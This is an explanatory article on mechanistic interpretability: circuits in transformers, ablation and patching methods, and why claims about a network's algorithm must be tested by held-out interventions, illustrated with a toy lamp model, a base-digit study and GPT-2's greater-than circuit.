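# Reverse engineering neural network circuits: what counts as a verified algorithm, and why intervention is the test

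## What a circuit in a neural network is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks by finding the internal parts that produce a given behaviour and working out what those parts compute. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data, but it does not produce a description of how the network works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares reverse engineering a network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A circuit is a set of a network's parts, together with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour.

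The idea of a circuit comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, by following individual neurons and the weights between them. The incoming weights of one neuron in a middle layer show that it detects cars by adding up evidence for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. For the neurons that detect curves, the team also set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the mechanism, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They proposed a standard for such work: anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do.

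Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to the transformer, the design behind most language models. They studied only toy versions with at most two layers, and they left out the MLP layers described below, one of the two main kinds of component, because they had made much less progress understanding them.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Suppose a small model has learned to continue prompts such as "The lamp is on. Ann flips the switch. Bob ignores the switch. The lamp is now", where the right next token is "off". The lamp can start on or off, and Ann and Bob can each flip the switch or ignore it, so there are eight possible prompts.

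The model first looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum. Each layer of the model reads the current total, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the stream after layer i, aᵢ is what the layer's attention heads add, and mᵢ is what its MLP adds. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

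Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the word "now" might read from the word "on" near the start of the prompt and write a copy of that fact into the stream at "now". As a formula, the head's output at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at position j, W is a fixed matrix, and the Aᵢⱼ are attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Elhage and colleagues stress that this splits into two separate computations. Where the head looks is a matter of the attention weights, and these depend on the contents of both positions. What it copies depends only on the matrix W and the position it reads from.

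The split has observable consequences. In a one-layer model, suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The head reads from "keep" in both cases, and what it copies cannot depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". So it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights.

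An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In the simplest design, a neuron computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and replacing a negative result with zero. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. Because of the cut-off at zero, neurons can compute things that weighted sums alone cannot, such as whether exactly one of two people flipped a switch.

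After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from the components, apart from a rescaling step that most models apply first.

### The graph, and circuits inside it

Any component can read what any earlier component wrote, however many layers lie between them. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that much of this research uses, *MechRL* (2026) counts 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and roughly 32,000 edges. There are so many edges partly because each head reads the residual stream three times, twice to determine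 which positions it attends to and once for the information it copies.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adopts the definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph "responsible for a given behavior". The behaviour must be defined on a specified set of inputs, so a circuit for the eight lamp prompts may not explain how the model handles lamps in a novel. Researchers also choose how finely to divide the graph. They can treat a whole MLP layer as one node, or each neuron, or each neuron at each token position.

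Dividing a network into smaller parts does not always make it easier to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can give each feature one of these directions, and the resulting interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features occurred often,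 but stored more than two when they were rare. A neuron is one axis of such a space, and several feature directions can lie partly along the same axis, so the neuron responds to all of those features.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt the view, held by many researchers for some years, that circuits made of neurons would be hopelessly large. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right form when every other MLP neuron was held at its average activation. Measuring the neurons' activations rather than the layer's combined output was by itself enough to make the circuits about 100 times smaller. Subject-verb agreement is an easy case, with template sentences and two candidate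 answers, so the result does not show that neurons work equally well for every task.

### Measuring a change in the output

To find out what a component contributes, researchers change it and measure the effect on the model's output. The most common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If the lamp model gives "off" a logit of 5 and "on" a logit of 2, the logit difference is 3, and "off" is about 20 times as probable as "on" (e³ ≈ 20). A component that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't change the difference, which makes the measure useful for studying how the model chooses between the two words.

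In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to other measures, mainly because components add to logits and not to probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also warn that the difference grows if the right answer's logit rises or the wrong one's falls, so a change that only damages the model can look like an improvement.

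Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole output. For the full model's probabilities P and the altered model's probabilities Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

summed over all tokens t, and it equals zero only if the two agree everywhere. Say the full model gives "off" 0.80, "on" 0.10 and "dim" 0.10, and after some change the figures are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55. "Off" is still eight times as probable as "on", so the logit difference has not moved at all. The KL divergence is 0.45, and it reflects the fact that the model now prefers "dim". KL divergence also deals with components that push against the right answer. Removing one of those raises the logit difference, which can make a partial circuit look better than the full model, whereas KL divergence counts a departure in either direction as an error. The price is that it also picks up changes that have nothing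 to do with the behaviour under study.

### Three ways to remove a component

Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt, then running the rest of the model with that value. The researcher chooses the value. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resampling ablation uses the component's output on another randomly drawn prompt and averages the results over many draws.

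The choice changes the answer even in a small example. Suppose a head writes a number v, which is 6 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, and a later neuron adds max(0, v − 3) to the logit difference. If nothing else contributes, the logit difference is 3 on a prompt where v is 6.

| Ablation | Value written in place of 6 | Logit difference afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 |
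| Mean | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Resampling | 6 or 2, equally often | 3 or 0, average 1.5 | 1.5 |

The head never outputs 0 on any prompt, so zero ablation gives the later neuron an input it never receives in normal use. The head never outputs its average, 4, either, though 4 is closer to the real values. Resampling uses only values that the head outputs on real prompts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the model once, while resampling runs the model many times and averages the effects. The two methods give different results when later components respond non-linearly.

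The defect of resampling is that a value from another prompt can carry false information into the computation, for instance that the lamp started off when it started on. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and separate it from deletion, the loss of true information, which is what an ablation is supposed to measure. To estimate spoofing, they searched for the constant that harms the model least when it replaces a component's output. A constant holds no information about the prompt, so any extra damage under another ablation must come from spoofing. In GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the best constant for the median component did 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 18% of that of resampling and 33% of that of mean ablation. On this task, most of the importance that the standard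 methods assign to a typical component is therefore disruption caused by the method.

The problem gets worse when an experiment ablates many components at once. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test that could not distinguish better sets of heads from worse ones when it replaced the outputs of about a thousand heads with values unusually far from normal. The test could distinguish them when the replacement values were averages over closely matched prompts.

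### What a circuit claim asserts

"Responsible for a behaviour" can mean several quite different things, as the lamp model illustrates. Suppose researchers have traced the model's answers to an attention head H and two later MLP layers, M followed by N.

The weakest claim is that a component matters. Suppose mean-ablating H lowers the average logit difference over the eight prompts from 3 to 0. This shows that something the model needs passes through H, but not what it is. Ablation can also miss parts of a mechanism. If a second head carried the same facts, ablating H alone would change nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, and researchers have found "backup" heads that take over when the usual one is disabled.

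The claim that H, M and N suffice is stronger. To test it, the researchers ablate everything else and find, for example, that the logit difference falls only from 3 to 2.8. The entire network trivially suffices too, so the claim is interesting only if the set is small, and *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) therefore treats minimality as a separate requirement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses sufficiency in a second sense and tests it by activation patching, which means copying a component's value from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checking whether the behaviour appears. N alone would pass this test because its output already contains the results of H and M, so the two tests can give different results for the same component.

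The strongest claim is that the components compute a particular algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires such an explanation to give a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the places in the network that hold its steps. A mapping between the two matches internal values to the algorithm's variables. For the lamp, one candidate is that H gathers the three facts at the last word, M works out the lamp's state after Ann's turn, and N applies Bob's action to that state. In a rival account, H does the same, but M works out whether the two people's actions cancel, and N applies the result to the lamp's starting state.

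Both accounts give the right answer on all eight prompts and use exactly H, M and N. They differ only over what M's output represents. To tell the accounts apart, we can run the model on a prompt where the lamp starts on and nobody flips the switch, but replace M's output with its value from a prompt where the lamp starts off and nobody flips the switch. If the first account is right, M now holds "off", Bob does nothing, and the model should answer "off". If the second is right, M still holds "no net change", so the model should still answer "on".

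## Why an algorithm has to be tested by intervention

The two accounts of the lamp model predict the same answer on every prompt and differ only in what they predict when someone overwrites M's output. More generally, a claim about a model's algorithm implies what the output would be if an intermediate step had a different value. Outputs and activations recorded on ordinary inputs fit many such claims, but changing the step distinguishes between them. If researchers adjust an explanation until it matches the interventions they have already run, they have shown only that it fits those results. It still has to predict the results of new interventions.

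### What a claim about a step implies

The claim that M works out the lamp's state after Ann's turn implies that changing M's output from "on" to "off" would flip the model's answer. Without an implication of this kind, the claim would only restate which prompts lead to which answers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats an algorithm as essentially a complete causal graph (a diagram of which values depend on which others) that explains how a model will generalise.

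The case for testing by intervention can be traced to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* relies on James Woodward's interventionism, on which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or Y's probability, while all other variables stay fixed. The paper combines this with an idea from Peter Machamer, Carl Craver and other philosophers of science, that a mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, what the parts do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. By this standard, Millière and Buckner consider the network's own formula useless for explaining why the network behaves as it does in a specific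 context, even though the formula describes every multiplication correctly.

Mueller and colleagues express the effect of an intermediate value z as a difference between two runs on the same input x:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

IE stands for indirect effect, m is a measure of the output such as the logit difference, z₁ is the value z naturally takes on x, and z₂ is the substitute. The "do" means that the researcher sets z to z₂ instead of looking for an input on which z happens to equal z₂. In the lamp model, M's output naturally stands for "off" only on prompts where the lamp's starting state or Ann's action is different. If the answer also differs on those prompts, the change in the prompt could have affected it by a route that bypasses M. Overwriting M's output leaves the prompt unchanged, so any change in the answer must come from the change in M's output.

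### Reading a value and using it

Suppose two neurons, u₁ and u₂, both equal 1 when the lamp is on after Ann's turn and 0 when it is off. Bob ignores the switch throughout, to keep things simple. The logit of "on" minus the logit of "off" is

4u₁ + 0u₂ − 2

so u₂ has no effect on the output at all.

| Run | u₁ | u₂ | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, lamp on | 1 | 1 | 2 | on |
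| Ordinary, lamp off | 0 | 0 | −2 | off |
| Lamp on, 0 written into u₁ | 0 | 1 | −2 | off |
| Lamp on, 0 written into u₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 | on |

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's recorded activations. A probe on either u₁ or u₂ recovers the lamp's state perfectly. The false formula 4u₂ − 2 also matches the output of every ordinary run. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because u₁ and u₂ are equal on all of them. The two interventions in the lower half of the table show that the formula is false.

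Millière and Buckner compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made when its block letters are thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could do this, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. They adopt three conditions for a pattern of activation to represent a feature: it must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be able to misrepresent the feature. A probe tests only the first condition. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means.

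Research papers often blur the difference. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the kind of evidence behind each. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports, for instance when researchers write that a layer "encodes" something that a probe can merely decode from it. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to a young field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

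### The base-digit study

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found much the same situation as in the two-neuron example in a trained transformer. The task is to write a number N in base B and report one digit of the result, at position D counted from the right, starting at zero. In base 5 the number 47 is 142, because 47 = 1·25 + 4·5 + 2, so the answer for N = 47, B = 5 and D = 1 is 4. In general the answer is

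⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. The formula suggests an algorithm in stages. In the example, Bᴰ is 5, the quotient 47/5 is 9.4, rounding down gives 9, and the remainder after dividing 9 by 5 is 4.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch, with different random seeds, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data.

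Probe results were consistent with the staged algorithm, but they were weak evidence that training had produced its steps. Darade and Thorat fitted linear regressions to the residual stream at each position and layer and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction. At the token that states D, the power Bᴰ had an R² of 1.00 at layer 0 (the first layer), and the quotient and rounded quotient both reached 0.96 at layer 2. The final answer reached 0.94 at the last layer, at the output positions, where the model produces its answer. Regressions on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 for the power and 0.50 for the quotients, so simple correlations with the inputs could not account for the result. However, some of the intermediate quantities were nearly as easy to decode from untrained networks with random weights as from the trained models.

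Darade and Thorat tested what the output positions take from the D token by blocking attention from those positions to it. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when they blocked layers 4 to 9, but fell to 91% when they blocked layers 2 to 9 and to 35% when they blocked layers 1 to 9. So the models depend mostly on what the output positions read from the token in the early layers. This fits poorly with the idea that the models finish computing the quotient before the output positions read it, but doesn't refute it, since the quotient was already highly decodable in the early layers.

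Darade and Thorat got a much clearer answer from a swap. An attention head reads from a position through two vectors computed there: a key, which affects how much attention the position gets, and a value, which determines what the head copies. They replaced the D token's keys and values with those from another prompt, the donor. They did this at every layer, but only where the output positions read them. Each donor differed from the original prompt in exactly one of N, B and D and had a different answer.

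Suppose the original prompt is N = 47, B = 5, D = 1, with the answer 4, and the donor has N = 38 instead. The donor's rounded quotient is 7 and its answer is 2. If the D token passes the rounded quotient to the output positions, the model should take the remainder of 7 divided by 5 and answer 2. If the D token passes on only D, which is the same in both prompts, the model should still answer 4. In the experiment, the models kept the original answer in 100% of cases when the donor differed in N or in B. When the donor differed in D, they gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases.

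The three inputs might still combine somewhere else before the output positions. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that was enough for the task. The circuits they found kept about 20% of the candidate connections and still gave 93.4% correct answers. In these circuits, information about N, B and D travels along mostly separate routes and comes together only at the output positions. Of the 18 routes that appeared in at least one of the three circuits, 17 appeared in all three.

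These results refute the claim that the model computes the quotient at the D token and sends it to the output positions, but they do not establish what the model does instead. Darade and Thorat did not analyze the computation at the output positions, so the model may divide and round there. They also suggest why the quotient might appear at the D token without being used. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations that the output positions need may also run at the D token.

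### Fitting known interventions and predicting new ones

Interventions can also mislead if researchers choose the explanation after seeing the results. Suppose they have run ten swaps in the lamp model, each of which either flipped the answer or did not, and then go through a thousand candidate explanations that have nothing to do with the real mechanism. If each candidate gets each result right half the time, independently of the others, it matches all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the thousand matches all ten is

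1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62

The researchers would then probably have a false explanation that had predicted every result correctly. But it would again have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of correctly predicting the results of all ten new swaps.

Some methods have far more than a thousand candidates to choose from. They use gradient descent to search a continuous range of places in a network for the one that corresponds to a variable in an algorithm. Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers who use such methods assume, usually without saying so, that the search finds genuine correspondences and not statistical artefacts.

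A held-out intervention is one whose result played no part in finding, fitting or selecting the explanation. Darade and Thorat met this condition in their circuit search by finding each circuit on one set of examples, freezing it, and measuring its accuracy on another. They were less strict in an earlier experiment, where a swap confined to layer 1 switched about 68% of answers to the donor's. They had chosen that layer because of the blocking experiments, which they ran on the same test examples as the swap.

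An explanation may do well on new prompts only because they closely resemble the old ones, so a more informative test changes something that earlier interventions left alone. In the layer 1 swap, donors differed from the original prompts only in D, so the result could not show whether the route carries D or a quotient that depends on D. Later donors that differed in N or B made it possible to distinguish the two.

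Sharkey and colleagues argue that validating a hypothesis comes down to whether it predicts the network's behaviour well, and they complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. Lin and Liu searched ten interpretability papers, including several of the best known, for tests that could have falsified the papers' causal claims. They found none, though three papers did examine how sensitive their results were. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and had one person code them, so their count shows that the problem exists in prominent work but not how common it is.

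### States the network never enters

Zero ablation is not the only intervention that can put a network into a state no input would produce, and the network's behaviour in such a state may say little about how it normally works. Add a third neuron, u₃, to the earlier example, so that the logit difference is

4u₁ + 0u₂ − 4u₃ − 2

and suppose that u₃ is 0 on every ordinary prompt. When the lamp is on, writing 1 into u₃ changes the logit difference from 2 to −2 and the answer from "on" to "off". A researcher who believed that u₃ signals that the lamp is off would see exactly the predicted result, although u₃ plays no part in how the model normally answers.

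*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that various common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate hidden pathways like the one through u₃. The paper proposes a training penalty that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones, but the penalty has so far been tested only in simple settings, and the paper offers no principled method for telling which departures do damage. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains part of the difficulty, which is that nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

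Taking substitute values from real runs avoids the most unrealistic interventions, such as setting u₃ to 1, which no ordinary prompt would produce. Darade and Thorat switched from blocking attention to swapping vectors for much the same reason. But combining a value from one prompt with the remaining values from another can still create a state the network would never enter on its own.

Testing varied predictions gives further protection. The belief about u₃ implies that u₃ differs between prompts with the lamp on and prompts with the lamp off, which is false. If u₃ is supposed to be the only place holding the lamp's state, the belief also implies that overwriting u₁ makes no difference, which is false too. A hidden pathway can easily produce the predicted result for one swap, but is much less likely to do so for many different swaps, especially if the explanation predicts that some of them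 will change nothing.

### Lesions in a machine that people understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer. Engineers know how this chip works at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' results against that knowledge. In a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games.

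Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. Transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, so a transistor's importance for one game is weak evidence of its role, and Jonas and Kording are joking when they suggest there might be a "Donkey Kong transistor", after one of the games. Recording activity was no better, because the activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording display was directly related to it.

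This is a serious problem for anyone who uses ablation to discover algorithms. The lesions showed that certain parts matter, which is the weakest claim a researcher can make about a circuit. They did not test a claim about an algorithm, such as the claim that a group of transistors adds two binary digits. That claim is far more specific because it implies an output for each of the four pairs of inputs. If someone forces both inputs to 1, for example, the group should output a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. Jonas and Kording remark that the right structure would be "reasonably easy to test" if there were a way to hypothesise it. For the brain, they think that finding the hypothesis may be the hard part, and that guessing may never succeed if the brain is not simple.

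Disabling parts one at a time also tends to miss parts that work together. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) therefore compared single lesions with simultaneous ones in a small network that plays an arcade game. Lesioning several parts at once can reveal that they cooperate, but doesn't by itself identify what they compute.

### Reading the weights instead

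In the two-neuron example, we can tell without an experiment that u₂ does nothing, because its outgoing weight is zero. Real networks have occasionally been simple enough to understand by inspection too. According to Mueller and colleagues, Rumelhart and his co-authors examined every weight and activation of a small network in their 1986 work on backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks, and worked out the rules the network had learned. They did this without interventions, and Mueller and colleagues call it arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability.

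So an algorithm can also be established by reading the weights and doing arithmetic instead of running interventions. The claim still covers what happens under intervention, since anyone who knows that the logit difference is 4u₁ + 0u₂ − 2 can calculate every row of the table above, including the rows with interventions. For very small models, the arithmetic can amount to a proof.

Anyone explaining a larger network has to leave out some of its details. The complete wiring diagram of the MOS 6502 was enough to simulate the chip perfectly, but Jonas and Kording could not learn how the processor works from an automatic analysis of the diagram. Someone reading a language model's weights will concentrate on a few large ones and treat thousands of others as negligible. To call a weight negligible is to predict that the output would hardly change without it. In a network too large for exact calculation,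 the way to check this prediction is to remove the weight and measure how much the output changes.

### A working standard

We call an algorithm claim verified if it has a stated scope and has correctly predicted the results of held-out interventions. The scope specifies the inputs the claim covers, the parts of the network that implement each step, and the kinds of intervention whose results the claim should predict. For the lamp model, the scope might be the eight prompts and all swaps of M's output between them.

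The scope has to include the interventions because the score depends on them. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines such a score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. In tests that included circuits in GPT-2 small, Asiaee found that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support, and that results depended on the choice of interventions. Researchers who monitor results as they arrive, or who steer an experiment towards suspected failures, need statistics that account for these practices.

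Some researchers consider this standard too weak. Lin and Liu argue that "validation is not identification": good scores show that an explanation is consistent with the model, but concluding that the proposed mechanism is the cause requires further assumptions, such as that swapping activations does not activate a dormant parallel pathway. They want researchers to state these assumptions and test at least one. Joshi and colleagues make a related point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. Two explanations may likewise agree on every intervention anyone has tried and disagree on one nobody has thought of, so a verified algorithm can still turn out to be wrong.

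Other researchers doubt that interpretability needs verified algorithms at all. In 2025, Nanda and others set out a pragmatic position in which methods are judged by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. If a probe reliably detects harmful requests, for example, its users may not care whether the model itself uses the information. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task supports conclusions about new situations only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the task and fail elsewhere. A probe used only on familiar inputs doesn't require an account of the mechanism, but anyone predicting how a model will behave in new circumstances needs some reason to expect that the mechanism will stay the same.

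## How the heads and neurons behind a behaviour are found

To test a claim about the algorithm a model uses, researchers first need to know which parts of the model the claim should cover. Only some of GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP layers matter for any one behaviour. Researchers developed the main methods for finding these parts between 2020 and 2024. They first ran every intervention in full, and later estimated most of the results.

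Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) carried out one of the best-known manual searches in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They measured the probability difference, which is the total probability of the two-digit years after the start year minus the total probability of the others. It averaged 81.7% over 10,000 such sentences, so the model clearly prefers valid years.

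### Copying activations between two prompts

Activation patching, in its usual form, has four steps:

1. Choose a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in the respect under study.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the components' outputs.
3. Run the model on one of the prompts again, but overwrite one component's output with its value from the other prompt.
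4. Measure how much the model's output changes, then repeat for the next component.

Hanna and colleagues made corrupted prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally favours years after 32 will favour years after 01 if it receives this input instead. The probability difference then falls because the model gives more probability to years such as 15.

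The choice of corrupted prompt limits what the search can find. Both prompts are about how long a war lasted and call for a two-digit number. A component that detects either of those facts has much the same output on both prompts, so patching it changes almost nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring a model with prompts that differ only slightly, because small differences show more precisely what each component responds to. They recommend confirming a finished circuit with prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

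Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether a component's clean value is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the behaviour depends on that component. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that these tests can find different components.

Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and only C directly affects the model's output. All three output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If C is an AND gate, it outputs 1 only when A and B both do. Copying A's clean value into the corrupted run then has no effect, because B is still 0. Copying A's corrupted value into the clean run turns C off and changes the model's output.

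If C is an OR gate, it outputs 1 when either A or B does. Patching A's clean value into the corrupted run turns C on, but patching its corrupted value into the clean run doesn't change C, because B is still 1.

| Circuit | Found by denoising | Found by noising |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B, C |
| C = A OR B | A, B, C | C |

Both structures occur in real transformers. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and a head with a backup behaves like an OR gate. Backups usually make up for only part of the loss, about 70% according to *The Hydra Effect*. Noising can therefore often still detect the original head, though it underestimates the head's effect.

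### Changing one connection

When a researcher overwrites a component's output, every later component that takes it as input receives the new value, so the change could affect the answer directly or through any of those later components. Path patching separates these routes by passing the new value to one chosen later component and leaving the others' inputs unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to study indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of routes from input to output.

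Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their result to a running sum:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times in this formula, once for each route to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own copy of the input:

G = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

They can then put the corrupted input into one copy and the clean input into the other three. For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = max(0, z − 5), with a clean input of 2 and a corrupted input of 0. On the clean input, f₀ gives 4, f₁ gives 1, and the output is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7.

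| What receives f₀'s corrupted value | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ and the final sum (ordinary patching) | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 5 |
| f₁ only | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 |
| The final sum only | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 4 |

Ordinary patching shows that f₀ matters, and path patching shows that it matters mostly through its direct contribution to the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to check a well-known account of induction heads, which continue repeated text. In "I missed you so bad I missed you so", an induction head at the last word raises the probability of "bad". In the simplest version of the account, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head finds a token marked "so" and copies it. Working with a two-layer model without MLPs, they let the induction heads receive correct information only along the routes in this account. These routes explained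 28% of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised the figure to only 49%.

### The Greater-Than circuit

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to search backwards from the output of GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11. They first patched the direct connection from each of the 156 components to the logits. The largest effects came from MLPs 8 to 11 and one attention head in layer 9.

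They then looked for what feeds those MLPs. MLP 11 depends mainly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10, and MLP 10 depends mainly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and the head in layer 9, and MLP 8 depends on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The circuit needs attention heads because MLPs cannot fetch the start year from an earlier position, and the heads in the circuit do attend to the start year.

To test the result, Hanna and colleagues gave the 01 prompts to everything outside the circuit. The probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 72.7%. When they instead gave the 01 prompts only to the circuit, it fell to −36.6%, meaning that the model now gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. So the circuit is nearly sufficient for the behaviour, and it is also necessary. But both tests used the same kind of sentence and the same corruption as the search.

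Path patching also showed that MLP 8 affects the logits mainly through the later MLPs, while MLP 10 affects them mainly directly. Corrupting MLP 8's direct connection to the logits lowered performance by 14%, and corrupting its routes through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10 the figures were 56% and 16%. Hanna and colleagues then examined each component's contribution with the logit lens, which multiplies the component's output by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The heads' outputs favour the start year. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years after it, and MLP 11's output favours roughly the next 50 years. This suggests that the heads copy the start year to the last position and the MLPs do the comparison.

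Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct connection from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the logits. Most of the neurons had almost no effect. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because a neuron only scales one fixed vector. If it raises the logits of years after 60 relative to earlier ones, it does so whenever it is active, whatever the start year. But several neurons together can produce a cut-off that moves with the start year. Suppose one neuron raises the logits of years after 30 and is active when the start year is 30 or later, and another does the same for 60. Only the first is active for a start year of 45, but both are active for 75, so years after 60 get an additional boost. In the real model, the ten most important neurons together give a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one.

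How the MLPs use the start year is still unclear. The vectors they receive from the heads are arranged in order of year, which could support a comparison, but removing the dimensions that show this order hardly affected performance. Hanna and colleagues also erased all the year information that a linear probe could read from the heads' outputs, and the probability difference fell only to 64.7%. They conclude that the ordering may not fully explain the behaviour, and that the MLPs could be using something like a lookup table.

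The circuit also handles some other prompts. With everything else ablated, it recovered 89% of the model's performance on price ranges such as "from $ 1732 to $ 17". On lists of increasing years, it recovered only 68% until Hanna and colleagues added another MLP and two more heads. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts years after 1732.

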